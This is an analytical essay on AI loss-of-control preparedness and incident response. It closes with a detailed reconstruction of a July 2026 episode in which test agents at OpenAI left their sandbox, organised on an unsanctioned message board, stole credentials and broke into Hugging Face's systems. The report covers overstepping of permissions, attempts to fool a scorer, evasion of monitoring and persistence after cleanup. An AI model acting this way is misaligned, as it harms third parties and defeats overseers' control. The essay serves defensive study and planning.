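Even thorough measures at the largest developers would not cover everyone else who can run a capable model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They regard alignment as only one defence among many, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central.

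In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan describe resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Governments could enforce nuclear nonproliferation to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. MIRI disagrees, and its plan for an off switch depends on monitoring specialised chips. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, and that a single discovery that made training much cheaper could make the scheme ineffective.

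Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fight against computer worms. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at issuing repairs, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Similarly, tools that search software for flaws automatically have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. The change was still painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies would be at real risk.

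Email filters and browser warnings are particularly well suited to hostile AI because they protect the recipient regardless of who or what wrote the message. They would work the same way against a rogue agent trying to steal a password. Training models to refuse harmful requests has limited value, because a request for a persuasive email usually reads the same whether it is for an advertisement or a fraud.

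Kapoor and Narayanan blame politics for the neglect of resilience. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government has found difficult for decades. Restricting a few AI companies is simpler and feels fairer, because the burden falls on those who create the risk. Funding for resilience has grown. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports a $25 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation to make society more resilient to AI. The pledge makes it harder to argue that donors neglect the field, but the money has to be spent in places such as hospitals before it can fix their computers.

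Jackson offers governments and firms a more selfish reason to invest. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents regular, so a country that recovers well from them could eventually overtake one that developed advanced AI first. But Perrow's theory also suggests a problem for emergency teams, because tightly connected systems leave little time to notice an error and respond, and agents act quickly.

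In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting open models, partly so that defenders everywhere have good tools, but acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course may not be possible for models already released, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded.

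### Protecting infrastructure from a superintelligence

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that reliable safeguards may be feasible even against a superintelligence, though they say this still needs formal work and testing. They argue that any AI would remain subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers can build security on those limits. With these safeguards, an attack would take more time, computing power or energy and would be more likely to be noticed, but the researchers do not promise a perfect defence.

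In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret message, which an AI called AIvan tries to read. AIvan begins by finding stored keys, so the defenders move the keys offline. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, up to the invention of new physics, the defenders add shielding against radio signals and encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a truly random key as long as the message, which Alice and Bob never use again. Without the key, every possible message of that length is equally likely, so even unlimited intelligence cannot work out the right one. Most other encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and a much better mathematician might solve them.

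AIvan might persuade somebody to hand over the key instead. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion may not work and could expose AIvan, and that defenders can require several people to act together. If AIvan has a 20% chance of persuading any one guard, its chance of persuading all three guards whose agreement is required is 0.8%. This assumes the guards decide independently, but a convincing forged order from their commander might fool them all at once.

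Critics of the proposal, including some who would like it to succeed, reply that human attackers have already defeated many of these safeguards. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. They also point out that power stations, water supplies, weapons, laboratories and computer-controlled cars could all serve an attacker, and defenders have to secure every one of them because an attacker needs only one. Encrypting messages with a one-time pad cannot protect a power grid whose operators have to keep adjusting it. An AI that developed a new kind of weapon could also bypass defences designed for the old ones.

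Time may be the most serious constraint. Security engineers would need years to examine and rebuild so many systems, and they might not have that long if an AI's abilities grew rapidly. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* concludes that the tools for a crisis must exist long before it arrives. The task is also growing. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), warns that operators of US infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

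Even so, these critics see one great advantage in the idea. Aligning one company's model does not protect against a careless competitor's model or a criminal with a downloaded copy, but a power grid that could withstand attack would be safer from all of them.

### Staying unnoticed at every step

An attacker needs only one weakness, and is likely to find one when there are many targets. If a country has 500 essential sites and each has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is more than 99%. But getting in is rarely enough. An intruder usually has to explore the network, gain further access and reach the equipment it wants, and somebody could notice at any point. If an attack takes 20 steps and each carries a 10% risk of detection, the chance of finishing unnoticed is about 12%.

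That result depends heavily on how well people are watching, since a long attack gives defenders many chances to catch the intruder only if somebody is looking. With a 2% risk of detection at each step, the intruder's chance of success rises to 67%. According to Scientific American, the agent in the July case carried out thousands of actions. OpenAI said afterwards that it had added monitoring of an agent's full sequence of actions, and Casper inferred from this that it had previously lacked such monitoring.

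The calculation also assumes that the chance of detection at each step is independent of the others. A capable system might learn which actions attract attention and avoid them, making its later steps harder to detect. It might also not have to stay hidden until the end. If it can do its damage within a minute of an alarm, a team that takes an hour to respond will learn what happened but be too late to prevent it.

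Large numbers of copies help both the attacker and the defenders. If 20 copies each make an independent attempt with a 12% chance of staying unnoticed, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 90%. But defenders would notice an average of 17 or 18 of the 20 attempts. Those failures could lead them to any hidden copies if the victims compared what they had found and realised that the attempts had a common source. This is a good argument for monitoring and sharing information, but it does not show that an attacker would fail.

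### How capable a system the view assumes

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their optimism depends on AI not becoming meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They believe it will not, and say that control is much more tractable if they are right. They also predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think many tests of persuasion prove little because participants give up nothing by changing their minds, or perhaps a £20 bonus that goes to charity. AI has become more persuasive since 2025, but persuading someone to donate money is still very different from persuading an engineer to sabotage a power station.

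Kapoor and colleagues now think that AI is improving rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check, and that the gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks is widening. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This gives some reason to doubt that current systems could run a long campaign to obtain money and computers while evading the people looking for them. It gives less reason to doubt their ability to hack, because a program can usually check at once whether an attempt to break into a computer has worked.

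The view is most convincing for a system still on its developer's machines. One company can isolate the system, restrict its permissions and watch what it does, and the companies could have fixed much of what went wrong in 2026. The view also holds for systems that have reached other organisations, where those organisations have good security staff. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse than it was at Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan consider both hospitals and power grids poorly defended.

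This argument is much weaker once copies of the AI can keep themselves running around the world. In a separate RAND paper, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools would probably not reliably counter a rogue AI that had spread globally. Stronger hospitals and power grids would still limit the harm such a system could do, but not eliminate it.

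## The case that containment depends on plans made beforehand

Proponents of the third view think containment will often depend on whether someone decided in advance when to act, who should act and what they should use. They accept that ordinary security tools often work and that responders may have very little time. But nobody had the job of stopping the Morris worm in 1988, and proponents think responders could be just as unprepared for an AI incident.

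Suppose a company has to revoke every credential its AI agents hold. If it keeps an up-to-date list and lets the engineer on duty act alone, this might take ten minutes. Without those preparations, the same job with the same tools could take until morning, because the engineer would have to track down the credentials, wake a manager and persuade him to cut off paying customers on doubtful evidence.

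The delay matters only if containment would work at first but not later. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes one such period, when a highly capable system has just begun to operate independently but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. A plan could determine whether containment succeeds during that period, but it would add little against an agent on a single isolated machine or a system that already has hidden copies around the world. The case for preparation is strongest if many serious incidents fall between these extremes, and nobody has enough experience to know whether they do.

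### What the proposals would have responders do

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) made an early version of the argument for the US government. In one of its scenarios, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research about tenfold and gradually loses track of what the system is doing. Within 48 hours of detecting the danger, the government would halt work on the system, secure its weights and bring together experts on AI and national security.

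A warning has to reach someone who understands it. Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official might not know whom to tell about a report, or that a senior official might not see why an AI system's skill at AI research is a security threat. They recommend a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, and plans with clear triggers, simple flowcharts and contact details for AI companies and computing providers. They also suggest interviewing researchers at the leading developers regularly, perhaps monthly, because they are likely to notice trouble first.

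Somani and colleagues point out that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks, and that a model may behave differently once it is in use. They want governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and how to recognise it. Until there are agreed thresholds, an engineer who finds something alarming has no standard to compare it with. Somani and colleagues also want developers to prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible.

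The playbook by Stix and colleagues is mostly about what to do before an incident. For each AI system, its owner would ask where it works, what it can reach and what it may do there, and then apply the principle of least privilege. Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to erode these limits. Society would then reach what they call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has enough ability and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. An ordinary malfunction could trigger that loss of control, even in a system with exactly the goals its developers intended.

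They conclude from this that society will very probably face a loss of control eventually, and that governments need emergency plans that are easy to put into effect. Small risks do add up. If each of 1,000 deployments had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. But the real figures are unknown, and the risk per deployment could fall as engineers learn from smaller failures.

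Gruetzemacher gives the most detail about the response itself, and separates adversarial from accidental loss of control. In an adversarial incident, an AI system deliberately works against the people trying to control it. Responders escalate in steps, with more senior people authorising each one, and keep every measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. In an accidental incident, people lose control for structural reasons, such as many AI systems interacting faster than anyone can supervise them. For these incidents, Gruetzemacher prefers automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices collapse.

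There are three classes of severity, and the measures in each target things an AI system needs, such as data centres, networks and electricity. Class 0 measures affect at most a single data centre. In a Class 1 adversarial incident, responders might split up networks and deny the system computing power across several countries. In a Class 1 accident, regulators would order shutdowns they had arranged beforehand. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

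Gruetzemacher suggests using each class of measures only when the damage from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measures would do. Read literally, this would make responders wait until the damage had happened, so it makes more sense to count the damage they expect. A 10% chance of a $50 billion loss is an expected loss of $5 billion, which would justify a shutdown costing $2 billion.

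| Proposal | How it grades severity | What the grade is for |
|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Triggers or "red lines" for particular emergencies | Activating the plan for that emergency |
| Somani and colleagues | Shared criteria, which governments and developers have yet to agree | Recognising loss of control and escalating it |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation, bounded and strict loss of control, by harm and difficulty of interruption | Separating minor failures from national or existential threats |
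| Gruetzemacher | Classes 0 to 2, by how much disruption the incident justifies | Choosing measures, separately for adversarial and accidental incidents |

### Acting before there is damage to measure

A scale based on damage is hard to use in the first hours of an incident. An AI system that had copied its weights to a hidden server, and done nothing else, would have caused almost no damage so far. Stix and colleagues also grade incidents by how hard they are to interrupt, but when they placed 12 scenarios from the literature on their scale, they used the same estimate of economic cost for both measures. An incident that had caused little damage so far but was very hard to stop would therefore not stand out.

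*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes escalating an incident immediately if model weights have been stolen or the developer has lost control, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. A developer might detect the theft but have no way to see what happened to the weights afterwards. The World Health Organization has a similar rule for smallpox, requiring countries to report any case, however few people are ill.

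They also group incidents that share a cause. Ten companies might each dismiss a small break-in that would look serious if someone put the ten reports together. EU rules already require financial firms to group related computer incidents this way.

The group tested its criteria on ten documented incidents, then varied the details to see what would change the result. Under the criteria, five incidents called for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack. They worked less well for harm that built up gradually. A case of an autonomous agent pursuing its own strategy produced only an alert, and a case in which someone had failed to pass on a credible warning was discarded. The discard is not necessarily a mistake, since it means only that other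 countries need not respond.

### An agent on a neighbour's servers

A mapping firm might use an AI agent to sort satellite images. At 11 p.m., an engineer notices that the agent has been running part of the job, without permission, on a freight company's servers in the same data centre. Under a plan that combined these proposals, unauthorised use of another organisation's machines would be one of the triggers, so she would call the security lead on duty without first having to work out whether the agent was dangerous.

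The security lead phones the freight company, the developer of the agent's model and the operator of the data centre. He uses a printed list of numbers, because an agent with access to the firm's email could read a warning sent that way. He then tells the firm's lawyer and the national CERT.

Meanwhile the engineer isolates the agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends revoking its credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic, freezing its queue of tasks and taking a snapshot of the environment it runs in. She also saves its logs, conversation history and memory. If she deleted the agent instead, investigators might never find out which other systems it had reached.

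*AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks plans of this kind third for cost-effectiveness in its research agenda and describes different roles for the other organisations. The developer can withdraw access to the model, isolate the servers that run it, restrict what other agents may do or return to an earlier version known to be safe. The freight company would search its own servers for accounts or programs the agent had left behind, and deal with the police and regulators.

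The security lead needs to reach someone at the developer who can do this. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied what leading developers have published about their safety arrangements. They found a named person or body with authority to expand a system's use, but none with authority to pause or restrict a system, or with responsibility for reporting incidents. Developers may have settled these matters privately, but that would not help a customer who had to find the right person at midnight.

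If the activity stops once the credentials are gone, and nobody finds anything else, the incident is a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale and Class 0 on Gruetzemacher's. The two firms can repair the damage themselves.

The incident becomes more serious if the activity continues, because the agent must then have another way in or another copy running. Evidence that the agent tried to hide would also raise the severity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists scheming and deception among its seven warning indicators. In either case, the responders should treat the incident as adversarial and keep their measures in place until they have checked that the threat is gone. If the developer found that weights had been stolen, or that it could not stop the system, it would alert the government at once. If it found the same behaviour at nine other customers,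 it would report all ten cases as one incident.

The freight company's business also matters, because losing a server that controls the cranes at a port could soon interrupt food supplies, while losing one that prints invoices would only be a nuisance. If some of the affected machines were abroad, responders would also need help from other countries. Chatham House, a London policy institute, wants international organisations to have protocols ready for this, because these organisations can use their own procedures without waiting for states to negotiate a treaty.

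At Class 1, the government might ask a cloud company to shut down all its data centres in a region. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump here because a system that has spread beyond one data centre is unlikely to be in only two or three. When the machines come back, they should start in a restricted "safe mode" until responders have checked them. Otherwise, a surviving copy of the system could start again as soon as the restrictions ended.

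### Keeping essential services running

Each step up the scale interrupts something people need, so a plan also has to cover how they will manage without it. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which operates the largest US pipeline for refined oil products. The attack affected accounting and billing but still disrupted the flow of oil to the East Coast. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by the retired US Army officer George Franco, suggests that the company may not have planned adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand.

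Franco wants essential services to have fallback procedures that work without computers or the internet. A waterworks would need valves that staff can turn by hand, printed instructions and enough people on each shift who have practised the procedures. A hospital would need paper records and a way to order medicines without its usual software. These skills fade without use, and automation gives people fewer chances to practise them.

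Franco recommends the US military's practice of having primary, alternate, contingency and emergency methods of communication. A regional power company might use email, switch to mobile phones if email failed, then to satellite phones, and finally send people by car. The methods have to be independent, so email, video calls and internet telephones count as one method if they all depend on the same network. Responders also need a way to reach the public. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would speak to people whose social media feeds were full of false messages.

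Outside help may be scarce. After a hurricane, the United States can send crews and supplies from states that the storm missed, but an AI-enabled attack could hit many regions at once. Franco points to Sweden and Taiwan, which have more developed civil defence programmes, and recommends local stocks of food, fuel, water and medicine.

Gruetzemacher argues that these preparations also make containment more likely, because leaders will hesitate to cut off a network if they think people will die as a result, and will hesitate less if hospitals and food distributors can cope for a few days. This partly answers Newman's concern that people would be unwilling to switch off a system they depend on. But Gruetzemacher notes that no government has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe, and doubts that plans for keeping governments running would work in a nationwide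 crisis. The argument is also much weaker for Class 2, because a few days of supplies would not make it safe to turn off the power across a continent for a month.

### Whether such plans would work

Nobody has tested these plans against a catastrophic loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues point out that no such event has ever happened, so there is no record for estimating how likely one is. Gomez and colleagues ran a useful trial, but they tested their own criteria on cases that somebody had already noticed and described.

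Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, so it does not explain how responders would tell an adversarial incident from an accidental one, even though their choice of measures depends on it. After an accident, responders can reset a circuit breaker quickly, but after an attack they should keep restrictions in place until they are sure it is safe to lift them. Mistaking an accident for an attack would prolong a disruptive shutdown, while the reverse mistake could let a dangerous system loose again. Treating unclear cases as adversarial therefore seems wiser, at least while the restrictions cause little disruption.

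Supporters reply that teams can rehearse much of the response without a real emergency. A company can time how long it takes to revoke every credential, or call each number on its contact list at three in the morning to see who answers. Governments have started to practise too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in three countries, and according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), China has issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services. Rehearsals are good for finding wrong phone numbers and gaps in authority, but they are less informative about how a system more capable than the organisers would behave.

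A capable system might also read the plan. Many of these proposals are public, and an agent inside a company's network might find the confidential details. Responders can keep the most sensitive parts, such as who holds which key, on paper, but they should assume that the system knows the general approach. They can still rely on measures that work even if the system knows about them, such as a switch that a person has to operate by hand. Gruetzemacher adds that an automatic circuit breaker should disconnect the system if anything interferes with the breaker.

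Gruetzemacher sees an advantage in the system knowing about the plan. If an AI expects people to be able and willing to contain it, it may decide that a takeover is too risky. This assumes that the system weighs risks this way and has something to lose. The same paper acknowledges that a system that expects its developer to replace it soon might take large risks anyway.

False confidence is harder to deal with. A company with a long response plan may feel safe giving its agents more access, which would cancel some of the plan's benefit. Officials may also take a quiet network as proof that an incident is over, even though a dormant copy of the AI system remains. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting restrictions then would leave people roughly where they started, except that the system may have learned from its first attempt.

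Researchers who propose containment plans also acknowledge their limits. Somani and colleagues caution that containment may fail if a system gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it, and Wasil and colleagues see few options for a government once someone has stolen a model's weights. A good plan would state such limits. It would also set targets that a team can fail to meet, such as cutting off every agent within 15 minutes, because a team that has just taken two hours is unlikely to be overconfident.

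## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the response to it

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to stop AI agents that were acting outside their developer's control. The agents started in a routine test at OpenAI, which had monitoring tools and staff on call, and broke into Hugging Face, which had its own security team. Both companies later published reconstructions of the incident, and OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records, so much of the response can be timed to the minute.

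In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a hidden code, or "flag". The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software from a shared internal package server. Many of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that had run out of legitimate methods looked for others, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach.

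OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on the package server. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents used the server as an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

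### Warnings before the intrusion

Agents had been misusing the package server since the spring. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training a task that depended on files it could not open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the server and failed, but in the process it stored a file there. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden access. OpenAI's account does not mention any action that followed.

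On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the server. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to network scanning in its research environment. Responders traced the scanning to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

Detection had therefore worked within about a day, and the responders had found the right source, but they misinterpreted what they found. OpenAI does not explain why, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so a scan from one of them probably looked less alarming than the same scan from an accountant's computer. A rule agreed in advance might have helped, such as stopping any run whose agents contact agents in other runs.

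Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. On 5 July responders found an account that the agents had created for themselves, along with other signs that an intruder had administrator-level control. They took the server offline, preserved its storage for investigators and revoked the agents' credentials. They opened the incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt server online by 01:16 the next morning. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. By ordinary incident-response standards, this was quick and fairly thorough.

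Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, an agent used it to reach a public website. Agents were exchanging messages on it again by 16:01 that day.

The responders had fixed the server but had not dealt with the agents' behaviour. The research model had been in training while other agents were leaving notes and reaching the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the model's training and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, partly because they sometimes earned a reward. OpenAI restarted the intruder after removing most of what it had left behind.

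The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of detection and response were unaware of the board and of the significance of its messages. They treated the event as a compromised server. If they had known that separate agents were organising themselves, they might have waited longer before restarting the tests.

In *AI 2027*, the fictional company regains control partly by cutting off its agents' shared memory. OpenAI accidentally did something similar when it replaced the server, which erased all the old messages. The agents were communicating again less than a day after the tests resumed, so cutting off communication gains little time if the same agents can set up a new channel.

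Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the intrusion unless it had led to a wider inquiry, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started in new runs from 7 July. The decision to resume was a better opportunity to prevent the attack, which could not have happened that week without that decision. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It estimates that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

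### Four and a half days in July

The main message board opened on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. However, they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool this scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

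Some of the agents thought that test data stored on Hugging Face might reveal how the scorer worked. On 9 July agents took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open to the internet, and used it as their base. At 09:41 on 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. At 04:38 on 11 July a dataset that an agent had prepared caused one of Hugging Face's machines to return internal data, including more credentials. Agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07 that day.

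In under 13 hours, the intruders went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one. Much of this reach came from an ordinary mistake. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a shared account had far more access than it needed, so one stolen credential opened several clusters at once. Limiting the account to the access it needed, a practice called least privilege, would have made this step harder.

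Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* covers 17,613 recovered actions, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. There were 3,779 on the first day, 1,135 on the second, 7,677 on the third, 3,892 on the fourth and 1,130 on the last. The agents spent much of the first two days outside Hugging Face's systems, preparing and looking for a way in.

Even on 11 July, the busiest day, the recovered actions average only about one every 11 seconds. A team of skilled human intruders working in shifts could match that rate, but would find it harder to change plans as quickly as the agents did. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack when one of them confirmed that it could read internal files. Participation then climbed rapidly to more than 90%. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects, divided up the work and carried on through the night. Defenders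 who estimate an attacker's speed from its rate of commands would therefore miss much of the danger.

OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of the programs that process datasets for Hugging Face and had downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with security tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and software that its users download. The agents could probably have done much more harm with the access they had, but doing so was of no use to them.

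### What ended the attack

Hugging Face's response time, from the first leak of internal data to the last recorded action, was 57 hours and 36 minutes. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but according to noze's summary, the alerts were not given high enough priority and nobody put them together in time. The break-in also ran over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

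In Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says Hugging Face believes it won because it caught the attack before the humans who had started it became involved. At that point nobody outside OpenAI knew where the agents came from. In fact, no human was directing the attack, and nobody at OpenAI was waiting to take over.

The attack had also weakened before Hugging Face shut the agents out. Around 01:30 on 12 July, more than 36 hours before the last action at Hugging Face, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably ended these runs. The agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, as they probably would have if their budgets were about to run out together. Nobody has publicly identified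 the process, but it was not a response to the attack, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

Disappointment probably contributed too. The agents had found nothing useful about the scorer, and a leading organiser on the message board appeared to lose interest when others could find no link between Hugging Face's systems and the test.

However, the remaining agents were still dangerous. Hugging Face recovered 5,022 actions from 12 and 13 July, and most of that period came after the mass stop. Over those two days, agents collected more credentials, connected their outside base to the company's private network and copied source code. On 13 July Hugging Face revoked credentials, cut off network access and asked Modal to remove the agents from their base. One agent posted on the message board that its credential was no longer valid. Another decided that the service was overloaded and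 waited for it to recover.

Containment therefore worked against a reduced group that did not seem to realise anyone was fighting back. It is much less clear that containment would have worked on the evening of 11 July, when hundreds of agents were active and the coordinators were still assigning tasks. Hugging Face could also protect only its own systems. The message board survived at OpenAI, where later agents rediscovered it and continued to break into the company's infrastructure.

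### A week before the companies made the connection

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, having already reported it to the police. It knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model the agents ran on. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the attack but could not name its source.

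OpenAI made the connection that same day, while investigating a separate alarm about its own systems. It found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because an attacker had stolen them, and that its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) highlights this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

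Seven days had passed since the last action at Hugging Face, and four since the disclosure. Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not who it was. OpenAI, which knew which agents it was running, was unaware that they had broken into another company. Modal and the provider of the outside account could each have held further evidence. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after 13 July, the alarm on 19 July might not have been raised, and it could have taken considerably longer for anyone to connect the intrusion to OpenAI's agents.

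Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from the lab. This time several companies had responders, but each team looked after its own network, and in its account OpenAI does not credit a CERT with helping to connect them. The two companies moved quickly once they had compared their evidence, and OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

### The response on 19 July

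OpenAI learned what had happened after a new round of intrusions into its own systems set off an alarm. Agents running on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. Ending the original runs would not have prevented this, because the key still worked.

OpenAI's timeline allows a comparison between what the agents did that day and what the responders did.

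| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual use of access rights | – |
| 14:43 | Agents steal further credentials, which give them access to 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a host machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account on the package server | 4 h 45 min |
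| 17:34 | Agents obtain the flag for one of the test tasks | 5 h 31 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |
| 00:55 on 20 July | Responders delete the new administrator account | 12 h 52 min |

The agents solved their task three minutes before anyone began trying to stop them. By then they had also taken control of part of the testing infrastructure other agents relied on. The 956 secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. An agent determined to stay undetected might have tried to use these credentials against the responders.

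OpenAI does not say how much of the five and a half hours went to recognition, decision and execution. The first alert concerned access rights, and staff had to work out that it came from an evaluation. The timing may also have slowed the response. 19 July was a Sunday, and 12:03 UTC is 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came at a weekend, the second just after the Independence Day holiday. OpenAI does not say who was on duty on any of these days, and the pattern may be a coincidence.

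If the responders had followed OpenAI's later 30-minute rule, they would have paused the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. Their existing tools were enough to do this, but they would have had to act before they understood what was happening.

### Cleaning up until 29 July

In the first hours of 20 July, the responders ended six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. During the day they blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outbound network access for the test environment. They also removed the package server from that environment and started to rebuild the cluster the agents had compromised.

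By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using the research model's family was shut down, and had locked away the model weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this last version did any harm, but the company took ten days from the alert to find it, including six days after the report that everything was off. OpenAI was searching its own machines and had records of what they were running, and no agent was trying to hide the version. Finding copies that an AI had deliberately hidden on other people's machines would be much harder.

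### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass a test. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in accessing the scorer or information about it. Hugging Face had at first assumed that the aim was to steal answers. Many agents also sought those, but most already had their flags and seemed to treat a flag as worthless unless they could make it look honestly earned.

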